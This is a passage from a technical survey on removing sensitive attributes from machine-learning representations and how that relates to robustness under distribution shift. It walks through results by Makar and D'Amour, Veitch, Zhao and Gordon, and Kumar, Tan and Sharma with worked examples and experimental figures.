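Their third proposition is that the same classifier violates independence whenever label and attribute are correlated. For example, on the 1,000 biographies, the classifier that errs on 15% of every group predicts "surgeon" for 85% of the 450 male surgeons and 15% of the 50 male nurses. That is 390 of the 500 men, or 78%, compared with 110 of the 500 women, or 22%. The classifier predicts "surgeon" at the same rate for men and women in the same profession, but more of the men are surgeons. At 50% alignment, it would predict "surgeon" for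 half of each gender.

If gender cannot be recovered from a representation on the skewed data, the predictions of every head on top of it must be independent of gender on that data. Fully removing gender from the representation on skewed data therefore rules out the most accurate robust classifier in this setting, but removing it within each label does not.

### Removing the attribute from a reweighted sample

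One way to enforce separation is to penalise differences between men's and women's representations within each label during training. Makar, Packer and colleagues (2021), in *Causally Motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels*, proposed a less direct way. They weight the training examples so that the sample imitates the balanced distribution, and remove the attribute from that weighted sample. The weight of an example is

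u(y, a) = P(y) · P(a) / P(y, a).

In the 1,000 biographies, each male surgeon and each female nurse gets a weight of 0.25/0.45, or about 0.56. Each female surgeon and each male nurse gets 0.25/0.05, or 5. All four groups then have a total weight of 250. The encoder and the head together minimise

Σᵢ uᵢ ℓ(h(φ(xᵢ)), yᵢ) + α · MMD²(men, women),

where ℓ is the loss on one example, α sets the strength of the penalty, and the maximum mean discrepancy compares the weighted representations of men and women. In the weighted sample X* is independent of gender, so the penalty can reach zero without removing any information about X*.

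Makar and colleagues argue that the method needs both the weights and the penalty. The penalty alone would enforce independence on the skewed data and bias the classifier. Training with only the weights would lead to the right classifier given unlimited data, but the results are noisy in a small sample because a few examples carry much of the weight. By a standard rule of thumb, the 1,000 weighted biographies estimate an average about as precisely as 360 equally weighted ones.

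They also proved a bound for the case where the penalty doesn't reach zero. If the discrepancy on the balanced distribution is at most τ, the loss under any other alignment exceeds the loss on that distribution by less than 2τ. The bound requires the representation to determine the label exactly and the loss to meet a technical condition. The duties score would not meet the first requirement, since it indicates the wrong profession for one person in five.

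### Pneumonia and sex in chest X-rays

Makar and D'Amour tested the theory on CheXpert, a public collection of 224,316 chest X-rays from 65,240 patients. They kept patients who clearly had pneumonia and patients with no finding, and left out people with other lung conditions, which can look similar. This left 21,232 X-ray studies. They used 70% for training and validation and held out the rest for testing.

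They then created a correlation between sex and pneumonia by discarding many of the women without pneumonia. In the training data, 30% of patients had pneumonia. Women made up 90% of the patients with pneumonia, and men made up 90% of the healthy patients. Six test sets had alignments of 10%, 30%, 50%, 70%, 90% and 95%, with the share of pneumonia patients held constant. Because they changed only how many patients came from each group, the images within each group stayed comparable, as the theory requires.

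They trained the same image network in four ways, three of which used a discrepancy penalty. For those three, they discarded any setting whose discrepancy on validation data differed significantly from zero, then chose the remaining setting with the lowest loss. They measured AUROC on each test set and estimated its uncertainty from 1,000 random resamples.

| Training method | What the penalty compares | AUROC results |
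|---|---|---|
| No penalty | nothing | highest at the training alignment, then a quick fall as the alignment weakened or reversed |
| Marginal penalty | all men with all women | reliance on sex in the opposite direction |
| Conditional penalty | men with women, separately for sick and healthy patients | some reliance on sex, but less than with no penalty |
| Reweighted penalty | men with women in the weighted sample | lower than no penalty and the conditional penalty at the training alignment, best on the test sets least like the training data |

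The marginal penalty enforces independence between the network's predictions and sex. Because most of the women in the training data had pneumonia and most of the men did not, the network could equalise its predictions across the sexes only by using sex to offset that difference.

Makar and D'Amour also compared each model's robustness with its fairness. They measured robustness as the gap between a model's highest and lowest loss over the six test sets. Models that came closer to separation had smaller gaps, as the first proposition predicts. Independence showed no such pattern. The model trained with the marginal penalty came closer to independence than the one trained with the reweighted penalty, but it was less robust.

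The conditional penalty targets separation directly, so it should have worked. Makar and D'Amour point out that it is the same method as MinDiff, a tool for equalising error rates in Google's TensorFlow software. They attribute its weaker result to small samples. Training used batches of 64 images, and at these proportions a batch contains on average only two men with pneumonia to compare with the women. The reweighted penalty instead compares all the men in a batch with all the women. The conditional discrepancy in training also poorly predicted its value on new data, so they suggest comparing the training and validation values and switching to the reweighted penalty if they differ widely.

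The experiment supports the theory on a single dataset, and the researchers built the correlation in it to match the assumed graph. It can't show how often real changes between hospitals fit that graph.

### When the input produces the label

In other tasks, the input causes the label. Suppose a committee reads the biographies and decides whom to invite for an interview, and a classifier has to predict the invitations. The right condition then depends on why gender and invitations correlate.

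Veitch and colleagues answered this question for counterfactual invariance, the requirement that changing only the attribute and its effects would not change the prediction. A counterfactually invariant classifier can use only the part of the input that the attribute does not influence. In the interview example, if gender influences only the writing style, the classifier can use only the person's qualifications.

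Under confounding, a common cause of gender and invitation might be the hospital to which people apply. One hospital attracts mostly men and invites a larger share of its applicants. If men and women are equally qualified overall, a classifier that uses only qualifications recommends them at the same rate and so satisfies independence. It generally violates separation, because invited men more often come from the lenient hospital and so have weaker qualifications on average than invited women.

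The result reverses under selection. Suppose gender and invitations are unrelated among all applicants, but the archive keeps more files on invited men and rejected women. Because more of the men in the archive received invitations, men look better qualified there, so the classifier violates independence. Among invited people, men and women are equally qualified, so the classifier satisfies separation.

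| Task | Source of the correlation | What counterfactual invariance implies |
|---|---|---|
| Label produces input | confounding or selection | separation |
| Input produces label | confounding, no selection | independence |
| Input produces label | selection, no confounding, purely spurious | separation |

The association is purely spurious if, once the attribute is known, only the part of the input that the attribute does not influence gives further information about the label. In the selection example, this means the committee ignores writing style. If the committee preferred a style more common among men, gender would affect invitations through the text, and the archive could contain real differences between invited men and invited women.

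Removing the attribute altogether is compatible with robustness when the data are confounded in this way. Veitch and colleagues showed that in some tasks where the input causes the label, the best counterfactually invariant classifier satisfies independence. Applying the lesson from the X-rays and enforcing separation would rule out that classifier.

Whether reweighting works also depends on the causal graph. The weights u(y, a) don't change how the input depends on the label and attribute, so in the X-ray setting they remove only the unwanted correlation. But when the input determines the label, weighting people by their label also distorts that relationship. Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024) found in *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness* that balancing often fails to remove only the undesired dependencies and can interfere with regularisation, the techniques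 that limit a model's complexity during training.

### Measurement error and two kinds of selection

Anthis and Veitch (2023), in *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*, extended this analysis to three common sources of bias. They matched each source to one criterion that a classifier satisfies if and only if it is counterfactually invariant. This equivalence assumes that the association is purely spurious, that nothing in the causal graph causes the attribute, and that no causal effects cancel exactly.

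- **Measurement error** matches independence. A court's software might predict whether someone will commit another crime, while its training labels record only crimes that the authorities prosecuted. If race affects who faces prosecution but not who commits crimes, the labels contain a racial bias that the true outcome doesn't.
- **Selection on the label** matches separation. A dataset of laboratory tests might include sick people and wealthy people more often than others, which makes wealth and disease correlate within it.
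- **Selection on predictors** matches calibration, a condition that the previous cases did not involve. A bank might have repayment data only on the customers it attracted, and both their finances and their social group might have affected who those customers were.

Calibration means that a given prediction is equally reliable for both groups:

P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, A = 0) = P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, A = 1).

Independence, separation and calibration cannot all hold when the groups have different rates of the label. Choosing a criterion without knowing the source of the bias can therefore rule out the classifier one wants.

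Anthis and Veitch also proved that, under selection on predictors, the best counterfactually invariant classifier on the biased data is the most accurate classifier of any kind on the unbiased data. The same holds for selection on the label if the label is equally common in both datasets. They found no simple condition that guarantees this under measurement error, because a model trained on wrong labels learns to predict wrong labels.

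They checked this on census records, where the task is to predict whether a person has a high income. They added an artificial two-valued attribute that altered the recorded race of many people, and then introduced each kind of bias into the training data. The ordinary classifier received the attribute as an input. To make an invariant one, they averaged the ordinary classifier's predictions over both values of the attribute:

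f_inv(X) = P(A = 1) · f(X, 1) + P(A = 0) · f(X, 0).

| Source of bias | Ordinary, biased data | Invariant, biased data | Ordinary, unbiased data | Invariant, unbiased data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement error | 82.8% | 77.0% | 80.3% | 82.0% |
| Selection on the label | 87.7% | 86.1% | 85.7% | 86.6% |
| Selection on predictors | 86.6% | 86.6% | 87.0% | 87.0% |

The invariant classifier lost accuracy on the biased data in the first two cases. On the unbiased data, it gained about one point with selection on the label and 1.7 points with measurement error, where it still fell 4.7 points short of a model trained on unbiased data. With selection on predictors, the two classifiers performed almost identically. That fits the graph, since choosing people by their inputs and attribute doesn't change the relation between those inputs and the label, so invariance has little to correct.

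In each case the invariant classifier violated the matching criterion by at most 0.004 and the other two by 0.08 to 0.82. The gains in accuracy are small, however, and come from experiments with a simulated attribute and simulated biases.

### When the attribute causes the label

All the graphs so far assume that the attribute does not cause the true label. Blaas, Goliński and colleagues (2024), in *Considerations for Distribution Shift Robustness of Diagnostic Models in Healthcare*, examine what happens when it does. A high body mass index can cause thickening of the heart's main pumping chamber, and both affect an ECG. If a model trained in one population moves to a heavier one, heart disease becomes more common as well. The distributions to consider are now

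P_t(X, Y, A) = P(X | Y, A) · P(Y | A) · P_t(A).

The prediction that stays valid in this family is the probability of disease given both the ECG and the body mass index. By Bayes' rule,

P(Y | X, A) = P(X | Y, A) · P(Y | A) / P(X | A),

and none of the terms on the right depends on how common each body mass index is. The probability of disease given the ECG alone does depend on it, because that probability averages over the patients who could have produced the recording. Blaas and colleagues conclude that one should give the attribute to the model as an input, and that making the representation invariant to it will generally not produce robustness.

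Separation still keeps the error rates among sick people and among healthy people constant here, since P(X | Y, A) is fixed. But the total error can change because the share of sick people does.

Blaas and colleagues simulated an extreme case in which a higher biomarker reading pointed to disease in one group and to health in the other. The second group made up 40% of the training data. When its share rose above 80%, a classifier given only the biomarker did worse than random guessing, while one also given the group remained as accurate as any classifier with those inputs could be. The reweighted penalty of Makar and colleagues was not robust, even though Blaas and colleagues chose its settings based on its performance across the shifts. When they instead simulated the graph from the X-ray example, adding the attribute as an input no longer guaranteed robustness, and the reweighted penalty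 was slightly more robust than a classifier using the biomarker alone.

The difference was much smaller in real data. They used 21,837 ECG recordings and raised the share of patients over 74 in the test data from 25% to as much as 90%. Adding age as an input helped a little for some diagnoses and hurt for none. They suggest that the diseases affect the recordings much more strongly than age affects the diseases, so including age can improve the predictions only a little.

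Some labelled data from the new population can help decide which graph applies. Blaas and colleagues measured how common each diagnosis was within each age band and found that the rates stayed nearly constant as the age distribution shifted, as expected if only the attribute's distribution had changed. If the rates within age bands had changed, the family they assumed would have been wrong.

### Independence without invariance

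Veitch and colleagues derived independence and separation as consequences of counterfactual invariance, and researchers often use such conditions as tests or training penalties. In *Results on Counterfactual Invariance*, Fawkes and Evans (2023) argue that satisfying these conditions does not establish invariance. They agree that a classifier that fails the relevant condition cannot be counterfactually invariant, but satisfying it does not guarantee that any minimum number of predictions would stay the same if the attribute changed.

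The argument needs only two binary variables, gender and predicted occupation. Suppose a classifier predicts "surgeon" for half the men and half the women, so its predictions are independent of gender. Each person is one of four types: their prediction would always be "nurse", always be "surgeon", be "surgeon" only if they were a man, or be "surgeon" only if they were a woman. The same data would result whether the population was split evenly between the first two types, in which case no prediction would change with gender, or between the last two, in which case every prediction would change.

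In general, let q be the share of each gender for whom the classifier predicts "nurse", and λ the share of people for whom it would do so whatever their gender. The share of predictions that gender would not affect is

1 − 2q + 2λ.

We can determine q from the data, but not λ. When q is one half, λ can be anywhere from 0 to one half, and the share of unaffected predictions can be anywhere from 0 to 100%. The predictions are fully invariant only if that share is 100%.

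Anthis and Veitch proved that the matching criterion is equivalent to invariance, but they assumed that effects never cancel exactly. In the population of the third and fourth types, effects do cancel exactly, so their result does not apply. Researchers usually defend the assumption by arguing that exact cancellation would be an unlikely coincidence. That defence is weaker for a classifier trained with an independence penalty, because the training rewards any cancellation that lowers the penalty.

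The objection is weaker against Makar and D'Amour's first proposition, which derives risk invariance from separation without requiring individual predictions to be invariant. If male and female surgeons have the same error rate, changing the proportion of men and women among surgeons leaves the total error unchanged, even if the rates are equal only because errors cancel out. Other changes can make the rates unequal. Suppose half the people in every group have long biographies, and a classifier predicts "surgeon" for men with long biographies and women with short ones. It is right half the time in every group, so it satisfies separation. If 80% of biographies become long, it is right for about 80% of male surgeons and female nurses but only 20% of female surgeons and male nurses. Its accuracy is then 74% when the alignment is 90% and 26% when the alignment is 10%.

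Fawkes and Evans also question how often useful invariant classifiers exist. They proved that, for almost all causal models with discrete variables, a counterfactually invariant function can use only variables that the attribute does not affect. If gender affects every variable in such a model, an invariant classifier must give everybody the same answer. Makar and D'Amour avoid this result by assuming that one can compute X*, which the attribute does not affect, from an input that it does affect. Their description of the best robust classifier needs this assumption, but their first proposition does not, because its proof relies only on P(X | Y, A) staying fixed.

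## How can removing a bias create a new spurious link?

In Makar and D'Amour's X-ray experiment, a network penalised for any overall difference between men and women came to rely on sex in the opposite direction. This can happen when a label with two values is correlated with an attribute such as sex. If a representation carries some information about the label but is independent of the attribute overall, it must depend on the attribute among people with at least one of the two labels.

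### Equal rates, unequal errors

To prove this, assume that there is no such dependence. Take any value r of the representation, and suppose it has probability s for a surgeon and n for a nurse, whatever the person's gender. In the 1,000 biographies, 90% of the men and 10% of the women are surgeons, so

P(r | man) = 0.9s + 0.1n,

P(r | woman) = 0.1s + 0.9n.

The difference between the two is 0.8 × (s − n). Overall independence requires this difference to be zero, so s must equal n. If that holds for every value r, surgeons and nurses have the same distribution of representations, and the representation contains no information about profession. A representation can therefore keep some of that information and still be independent overall only if s or n differs between men and women. In other datasets, the 0.8 is replaced by the difference between the shares of men and women who are surgeons,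 which is zero only when label and attribute are uncorrelated.

The argument fails with three or more labels because the differences can cancel. Suppose a representation is +1 for every surgeon, −1 for every nurse, and +1 or −1 with equal probability for each dentist. If 25% of the men are surgeons, 50% are dentists and 25% are nurses, while 40% of the women are surgeons, 20% are dentists and 40% are nurses, then half of each gender gets +1. The representation is informative about profession but independent of gender, both overall and within each profession. However, this only works if the proportions happen to balance.

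Making a perfect classifier satisfy overall independence would reduce its accuracy. The classifier predicts "surgeon" for 450 men and 50 women. To give both genders a rate of 50%, it must predict "surgeon" for 250 of each.

| Group | People | Predicted "surgeon" before | Predicted "surgeon" after | Error rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male surgeons | 450 | 450 | 250 | 44.4% |
| Female surgeons | 50 | 50 | 50 | 0% |
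| Male nurses | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Female nurses | 450 | 0 | 200 | 44.4% |

The adjusted classifier mislabels 200 male surgeons and 200 female nurses, so its error on the training data is 40%. Its error would be 22.2% on a balanced sample, and only 4.4% if the 90% became 10%. The original classifier used only profession and made no errors in any of these cases. The adjusted classifier favours women over men in the same profession, and its accuracy changes with the correlation between gender and profession.

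A classifier can make this adjustment only if it can tell male surgeons from female surgeons. Without information about gender, it could equalise the rates only by discarding information about profession, for instance by guessing at random. Removing an attribute from skewed data can therefore either mix the attribute into the task features or destroy those features.

### A lower bound on the error

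Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved how much error independence must cause. If a classifier satisfies independence, then

error among men + error among women ≥ |P(surgeon | man) − P(surgeon | woman)|.

To prove the bound, suppose 90% of men and 10% of women are surgeons. If the classifier predicts "surgeon" for a share q of men, it must be wrong about at least |0.9 − q| of them. Independence makes q the same for women, so the classifier must be wrong about at least |q − 0.1| of them. These two minimums add up to at least 0.8, so at least one gender must have an error rate of 40% or more, whatever the encoder and the head. The adjusted classifier above reaches this bound exactly, with an error rate of 40% for each gender.

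The bound is lower when independence is only approximate. If the classifier's rates of predicting "surgeon" differ by 0.2 between men and women, the sum must be at least 0.6 by the same argument.

The bound counts both genders equally even if one is much rarer, so the average error can be low while the error for the rarer gender is high. Suppose there are 900 men and 100 women, and again 90% of the men and 10% of the women are surgeons. A classifier that labels every man correctly must also predict "surgeon" for 90% of the women, so it mislabels about 80 of them. Its error is 80% among women but only 8% overall.

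Zhao and Gordon also show that if the best decision rules for the two groups are similar, a representation that has the same distribution for both groups leads to similar error rates for men and women. Having similar error rates is a weaker property than robustness. The adjusted classifier misclassifies men and women at the same rate, yet it misclassifies 44.4% of male surgeons and no male nurses.

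On a balanced sample, the right-hand side of the bound is zero, so independence need not cost anything there.

### Why a gender probe also uses profession

The bound applies to exact or nearly exact independence, which most practical methods don't achieve. Methods that use a probe to find the attribute have a further problem, because the probe may not isolate it. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, studied this under conditions chosen to help the probe. They assumed that the representation already consists of separate task features and attribute features, and that a linear probe can predict the attribute perfectly from the attribute features alone. They proved that the probe may still use the task features, even though doing so would not improve its accuracy.

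The reason is the margin, the distance between a classifier's decision boundary and the nearest training example. A max-margin classifier makes this distance as large as possible. Logistic regression approaches the same solution on perfectly separable data if trained for long enough.

Suppose the encoder gives each person a profession number and a gender number, and the training data contain these vectors:

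| Group | Profession number | Gender number |
|---|---|---|
| Male surgeons | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Female surgeons | 0.6 | −2 |
| Male nurses | −0.6 | 2 |
| Female nurses | −0.6 | −0.8 |

A probe that uses only the gender number is always right. Its nearest examples are the male surgeons and the female nurses, at a distance of 0.8. Profession also predicts gender among these examples, so the probe can move its boundary further from them by also using the profession number. With weights (0.6, 0.8), the nearest examples are at a distance of 1, the widest possible margin. Max-margin training therefore selects this probe, even though it is no more accurate than the gender-only probe.

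The general lemma has the same form. If the task features linearly separate the attribute's values among the examples nearest the clean probe's decision boundary, then the max-margin probe gives the task features some weight. The correlation only has to hold at those few points, not across the whole dataset. When a single number represents the attribute, the condition is necessary as well as sufficient.

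Kumar, Tan and Sharma proved the corresponding result for the task classifier. A max-margin classifier of profession can put weight on gender, which is spuriously correlated with profession, even when the profession features alone would give perfect accuracy.

### One projection can make a fair classifier unfair

INLP deletes the direction that its probe uses. In the example, that direction is (0.6, 0.8), although deleting gender alone would require (0, 1).

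Consider two new people with vectors (1, 2) and (1, −2). They have the same profession number and different genders. The head looks only at the profession number and predicts "surgeon" when it is positive, so both people get "surgeon". The projection subtracts from each vector its component along (0.6, 0.8):

(1, 2) − 2.2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (−0.32, 0.24),

(1, −2) + 1.0 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.6, −1.2).

The same head now predicts "nurse" for the man and "surgeon" for the woman. In general, it predicts "surgeon" after the edit if the original profession number was more than 0.75 times the gender number. The classifier did not use gender before the edit, but now it requires stronger evidence to classify a man as a surgeon than to classify a woman as one, which is the same reversal as in the adjusted perfect classifier.

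Kumar, Tan and Sharma's theorem on INLP covers this case and a worse one. If the probe uses both kinds of feature, the first projection mixes them, and no later projection can separate them. If the probe uses only task features, the projection damages those and leaves the attribute unchanged. Each further round shrinks the vectors if its probe finds a new direction along which they vary, and enough rounds can reduce every vector to zero. In the two-number example, a second round would do this.

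Their theorem on adversarial training concerns a fixed representation followed by a trainable linear layer, whose output goes to both the task head and the adversary. Suppose the layer passes on only the profession features, as intended. Tilting it slightly towards gender can increase the task margin by moving the hardest cases further from the task's decision boundary, without moving anyone across it. The adversary classifies people by which side of a boundary they fall on, so its accuracy stays the same even though the layer now uses gender. Under further assumptions about the hardest cases, the tilted layer also scores better on the combined objective, so training would move away from the intended solution.

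### Testing removal on classifiers that need none

The proofs use max-margin training and neatly separated features, so Kumar, Tan and Sharma ran experiments without those restrictions. They used four datasets:

| Dataset | Task | Attribute |
|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | Does one sentence contradict another? | Negation words |
| Twitter-PAN16 | Does a tweet mention another user? | Author's gender |
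| Twitter-AAE | Is a tweet positive or negative? | Author's race, inferred partly from dialect |
| Synthetic-Text | Does a sentence contain number words? | Sentence length |

From each, they built versions with different alignments between label and attribute, from 50% (no correlation) to very strong correlation. They encoded the real data with RoBERTa, a pretrained language model that they fine-tuned on each task, and the synthetic sentences by adding up standard word vectors.

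To measure how far a classifier relies on the attribute, they defined a spuriousness score. Call the groups that go against the correlation the minority groups, which in the biographies are the 50 female surgeons and 50 male nurses. The score of a classifier f is

ψ(f) = |1 − (f's accuracy on the minority groups) / (a clean classifier's accuracy on them)|.

They estimated the clean classifier's accuracy by training on examples that all have the same attribute value, such as only women, since a constant attribute can't help predict the label. In the biographies, a clean classifier based on the duties score is right for 80% of people in the minority groups. A classifier that is right for 60% of them scores 0.25, and one that relies only on gender scores 1.

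The synthetic sentences allowed a direct check of the spuriousness score. Adding a meaningless filler word to a sentence changes only its length, so the resulting change in the predicted probability measures the classifier's reliance on length. Among adversarially trained classifiers, the score's correlation with this measure was 0.83 when 10% of the labels were wrong and 0.95 when 30% were.

The score can still fail to detect the kind of reliance that overall independence creates. Like the original perfect classifier, the adjusted one classifies everyone in the minority groups correctly, so its score is zero. All its errors are on male surgeons and female nurses, who are not included in the score. Measuring accuracy in all four groups reveals the problem.

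For INLP, the researchers started with classifiers trained only on examples with a single value of the attribute, so that the classifiers didn't use it. A good removal method should not change such a classifier's predictions. The researchers froze the encoder and the head, then applied INLP, training its probes on data with different alignments.

On the synthetic text, accuracy eventually fell to 50%, the level of guessing, at every alignment, and it fell faster when the correlation was stronger. On MultiNLI, the classifier's accuracy ended at chance for every alignment except 50%. On the two Twitter datasets, accuracy fell below 60%. The probes' spuriousness scores were high, which confirms that they had used task features to predict the attribute.

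Stopping removal as soon as task accuracy drops can still leave a classifier more dependent on the attribute than it was before. On the synthetic text with an alignment of 80%, stopping at the first drop left a classifier whose predicted probability changed by about 25% when only the sentence's length changed, more than before removal. This matches the two-number example, where one projection introduced gender into a fair classifier and a second would have erased everything.

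Some of this damage comes from keeping the old head on edited vectors. Retraining the head after every projection reduced reliance on length at the first drop from 25% to about 10%. Accuracy also fell less, but still by more than 20% at alignments above 80% on the synthetic text, MultiNLI and Twitter-AAE.

On MultiNLI, adversarial training gave lower spuriousness scores than ordinary training at every alignment, but the scores stayed well above zero. On the Twitter datasets, it did not significantly reduce them. None of the adversarial strengths tested brought the score to zero on the real data. On the synthetic text, ordinary training had a score of zero, while adversarial training did not. In a separate experiment with synthetic text, dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, did reduce reliance on length.

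They also applied the adversarial method to clean classifiers, this time trained on data where label and attribute were uncorrelated. Continued training with the adversary made these classifiers rely on the spurious attribute, both on MultiNLI and on the synthetic text. An adversary can therefore fail to keep a classifier clean, but it may not be the only cause. The combined objective includes the ordinary task loss, which by itself rewards shortcuts on correlated data.

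### How far the proofs reach

Both theorems assume a frozen representation, which Kumar, Tan and Sharma name as a limitation. A trainable encoder might find solutions that no linear layer on fixed features can reach. Their adversarial experiments address this by training the encoder, head and adversary together, but their INLP experiments keep the encoder frozen during removal, as is normal for that method.

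They conjecture that any method based on a probe will fail in similar ways. The result depends heavily on the data used to train the probe. In the two-number example, a probe trained only on surgeons separates men at (0.6, 0.8) from women at (0.6, −2). They all have the same profession number, so the max-margin probe uses only the gender number, and deleting its direction leaves the profession number intact. When Ravfogel and colleagues applied INLP to the biographies, they trained each probe within a single profession, which keeps the probe's direction from tilting toward profession in this way.

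One would then have to judge success within each profession too, because a probe trained on all the edited biographies could still predict gender from the profession number. If the procedure continued until that probe also failed, it would delete the profession number.

### Subtracting the attribute can write it into other features

Like probes, confound regression can create new links. Medical researchers often use this method, which predicts each input feature from the unwanted attribute by linear regression and keeps only the residual, the part that the regression doesn't explain. Hamdan, Love and colleagues (2023) found in *Confound-leakage* that this can add information about the attribute to the features.

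The duties score, coded as +1 or −1, shows how. Like LEACE, confound regression subtracts each gender's average, which is 0.48 for men and −0.48 for women:

| | Duties point to surgeon | Duties point to nurse |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 0.52 | −1.48 |
| Women | 1.48 | −0.52 |

The averages are now equal, but each of the four values belongs to only one gender. A decision tree, which classifies by comparing a number with thresholds, can therefore recover gender perfectly. Fitted to the 1,000 biographies, the tree would predict "surgeon" for 0.52 and −1.48, the two values that belong to men. It would reach 90% accuracy by using gender alone, which it couldn't do before the removal. A logistic regression on the same number would put its threshold at zero and still be right for 80% of every group.

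Hamdan and colleagues found the same pattern in real data. They tested ten public datasets in an extreme setting, where the attribute to be removed was the label itself. Removing it should make prediction harder, and with linear models it did. But decision trees improved on eight of the ten datasets, and random forests, which combine many trees, improved on seven. In a heart disease dataset, a tree using two binary features had 117 nodes and an AUROC of 0.74. After removal, a tree with five nodes reached 0.99, because tiny differences between the edited values identified the label.

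An improvement could also mean that the removal uncovered a genuine signal. To rule this out, the researchers shuffled each feature's values across people before the removal step, which destroys the feature's relation to the label. Any accuracy above chance must then come from the removal. On data about a bank's customers, AUROC with shuffled features was 0.48 without removal and 0.99 with it. The researchers also simulated weaker attributes, with label correlations from 0.2 to 0.8, and saw possible leakage in five of the ten datasets.

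Their medical example used data on 126 people, some with attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), and 6,016 measurements of their speech. A random forest diagnosed ADHD with an AUROC of 0.71. Removing age, sex, education and a depression score raised this to 0.86. The depression score, which had a correlation of 0.61 with the diagnosis, was mainly responsible for the increase. Removing it alone gave 0.91, and still gave 0.84 when the speech features were shuffled. Most of the apparent success could therefore come from depression, which the procedure was meant to exclude. That part of the accuracy would disappear in a group of patients where ADHD and depression were unrelated.

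Hamdan and colleagues traced the leakage to features with few possible values and to skewed distributions. In simulations, the leakage grew with the number of features. They didn't observe it with linear models. They note that shuffling can miss some cases, so passing a shuffling test doesn't rule out leakage.

### Removing the attribute separately for each label

If requiring overall independence causes the problem, one remedy is to require independence only among examples with the same label. Reimers, Bodesheim and colleagues proposed this in *Conditional Adversarial Debiasing* (2021) for images in which an attribute is correlated with the label because of how the images were collected. Their example is a driving system that detects standing water on roads. Because such roads are dangerous, all the pictures of them come from one test facility, so the background reveals the label.

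They proved that, for linear relationships, the best classifier violates overall independence but satisfies independence within each label, as in Makar and D'Amour's analysis. A penalty on overall dependence therefore pushes the network to weaken the link between its prediction and the true signal in the image. The conditional penalty doesn't, because the best classifier already satisfies independence within each label.

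The proof does not cover cases where the attribute affects the true label. Reimers and colleagues give the example of predicting absence from work, where sex affects the outcome through pregnancy.

They first tested the idea on tiny images of crosses and squares. In training, every cross was green and every square violet, but in the test, shape and colour were unrelated. When shape was the label, a network without debiasing reached 81.9% accuracy. Four existing methods lowered this to between 73.6% and 77.1%, while three versions of the conditional method raised it to between 84.0% and 85.4%. The comparison somewhat favours the conditional method, because the researchers tuned its settings on unbiased validation data but took the other methods' settings from earlier publications.

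They then used photographs of cats and dogs, varying the share of dogs with dark fur and giving the cats the opposite proportions. The table shows accuracy on an unbiased test set when they applied the same kernel-based measure of dependence either overall or within each label.

| Dark-furred dogs in training | No debiasing | Overall independence | Independence within labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 62.7% | 61.1% | 61.5% |
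| 10% | 80.0% | 75.9% | 80.1% |
| 20% | 84.5% | 81.6% | 85.5% |
| 50% | 85.9% | 86.3% | 86.0% |
| 80% | 82.9% | 82.0% | 83.6% |
| 90% | 77.3% | 75.7% | 79.1% |
| 100% | 61.2% | 60.6% | 61.6% |

With a strong but imperfect correlation, overall independence did worse than no debiasing. The conditional version avoided that loss, but it improved on the ordinary network by less than two points. At 0% and 100% it made almost no difference, as we would expect, because if all the dogs in the training data are light-furred, the penalty has no differences in fur colour among them to act on.

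Even a few exceptions to the correlation provide little data for estimating conditional dependence. Reimers and colleagues note that such estimates are less reliable with small samples. Makar and D'Amour had the same difficulty with their conditional penalty on chest X-rays, and preferred to reweight the data and then remove the attribute.

### Rare groups in skin images

Medical image datasets often contain very few cases that contradict the correlation. In *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Invariant Representation Learning for Addressing Subgroup Underrepresentation*, Kumar, Shrestha and colleagues (2023) tested adversarial removal on two collections of skin images.

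In the first, called ISIC, bandages originally appeared only in pictures of benign lesions. The researchers pasted bandages onto a small number of malignant ones, while each of the other three combinations had roughly 5,000 training images. They trained an adversary to detect bandages and showed the network the rare group more often. Accuracy on malignant lesions with bandages rose from 55.6% with ordinary training to 73.0%. However, the adversary could still recognise bandages on benign lesions, so the representation still encoded the attribute in the group that created the correlation. Showing the rare group more often may also explain some of the improvement, although this alone raised accuracy only to 59.3%.

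The researchers suggest that the main classifier relied so heavily on the bandages that it overpowered the adversary. They therefore trained the main classifier with group distributionally robust optimisation, which gives more weight to whichever group currently has the highest loss. After they refitted the head on a small balanced sample, accuracy in the worst group reached 80.0%. The adversary could no longer detect bandages, and images of the different groups were less clearly separated in the representation.

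On the second collection, called Fitzpatrick after a scale of skin types from 1 (lightest) to 6 (darkest), adversarial removal made the disparity worse. In the training data, malignant lesions were more common among people with light skin. Adversarial removal of skin type lowered the AUROC for detecting malignant lesions from 0.810 to 0.758 on the two darkest types, and from 0.747 to 0.633 on type 6 alone.

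Differences in how common the disease was don't seem large enough to explain this. Malignant lesions made up 15.4% of the images for type 1 and 9.6% for type 6, so a bound like Zhao and Gordon's would force only a small error. The combined method again did better, with an AUROC of 0.837 on malignant lesions for the two darkest types. In both collections, the adversary worked better once another method had discouraged use of the shortcut.

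## Can a model be robust while its representation still carries the bias?

Training can make a classifier robust while the attribute stays in its representation, and sometimes a probe can recover the attribute more easily than before. Removing an attribute from skewed data, by contrast, can leave a classifier relying on it more than before.

### Encoding an attribute and using it

Take again the encoder that turns each biography into a duties score d and a gender number g, which is +1 for men and −1 for women. A linear head computes

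score = w₁d + w₂g

and predicts "surgeon" when the score is positive. A probe can recover gender whatever the weights are, but the head uses it only if w₂ differs from zero. Two people with the same duties score and different genders then get scores that differ by 2w₂.

A model can use gender to varying degrees. If the duties score is always +1 or −1 and w₁ is larger than w₂, gender shifts the scores but never changes a prediction. In a representation with hundreds of dimensions, a linear head is unaffected by any feature orthogonal to its weights, even if a probe can detect that feature clearly.

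### Debiased BERT models encode their shortcuts more clearly

Mendelson and Belinkov tested what happens inside a language model when training discourages it from using a shortcut to make predictions. They fine-tuned BERT on SNLI and MultiNLI, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and on FEVER, where it decides whether evidence supports a claim. Shortcuts in these datasets include negation words and lexical overlap. When every word of the second sentence also appears in the first, the second often follows from it.

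All the debiasing methods start with a weak model that learns the shortcut, such as a very small network or a classifier that sees only overlap features. The main model then gains less from learning what the weak model already predicts.

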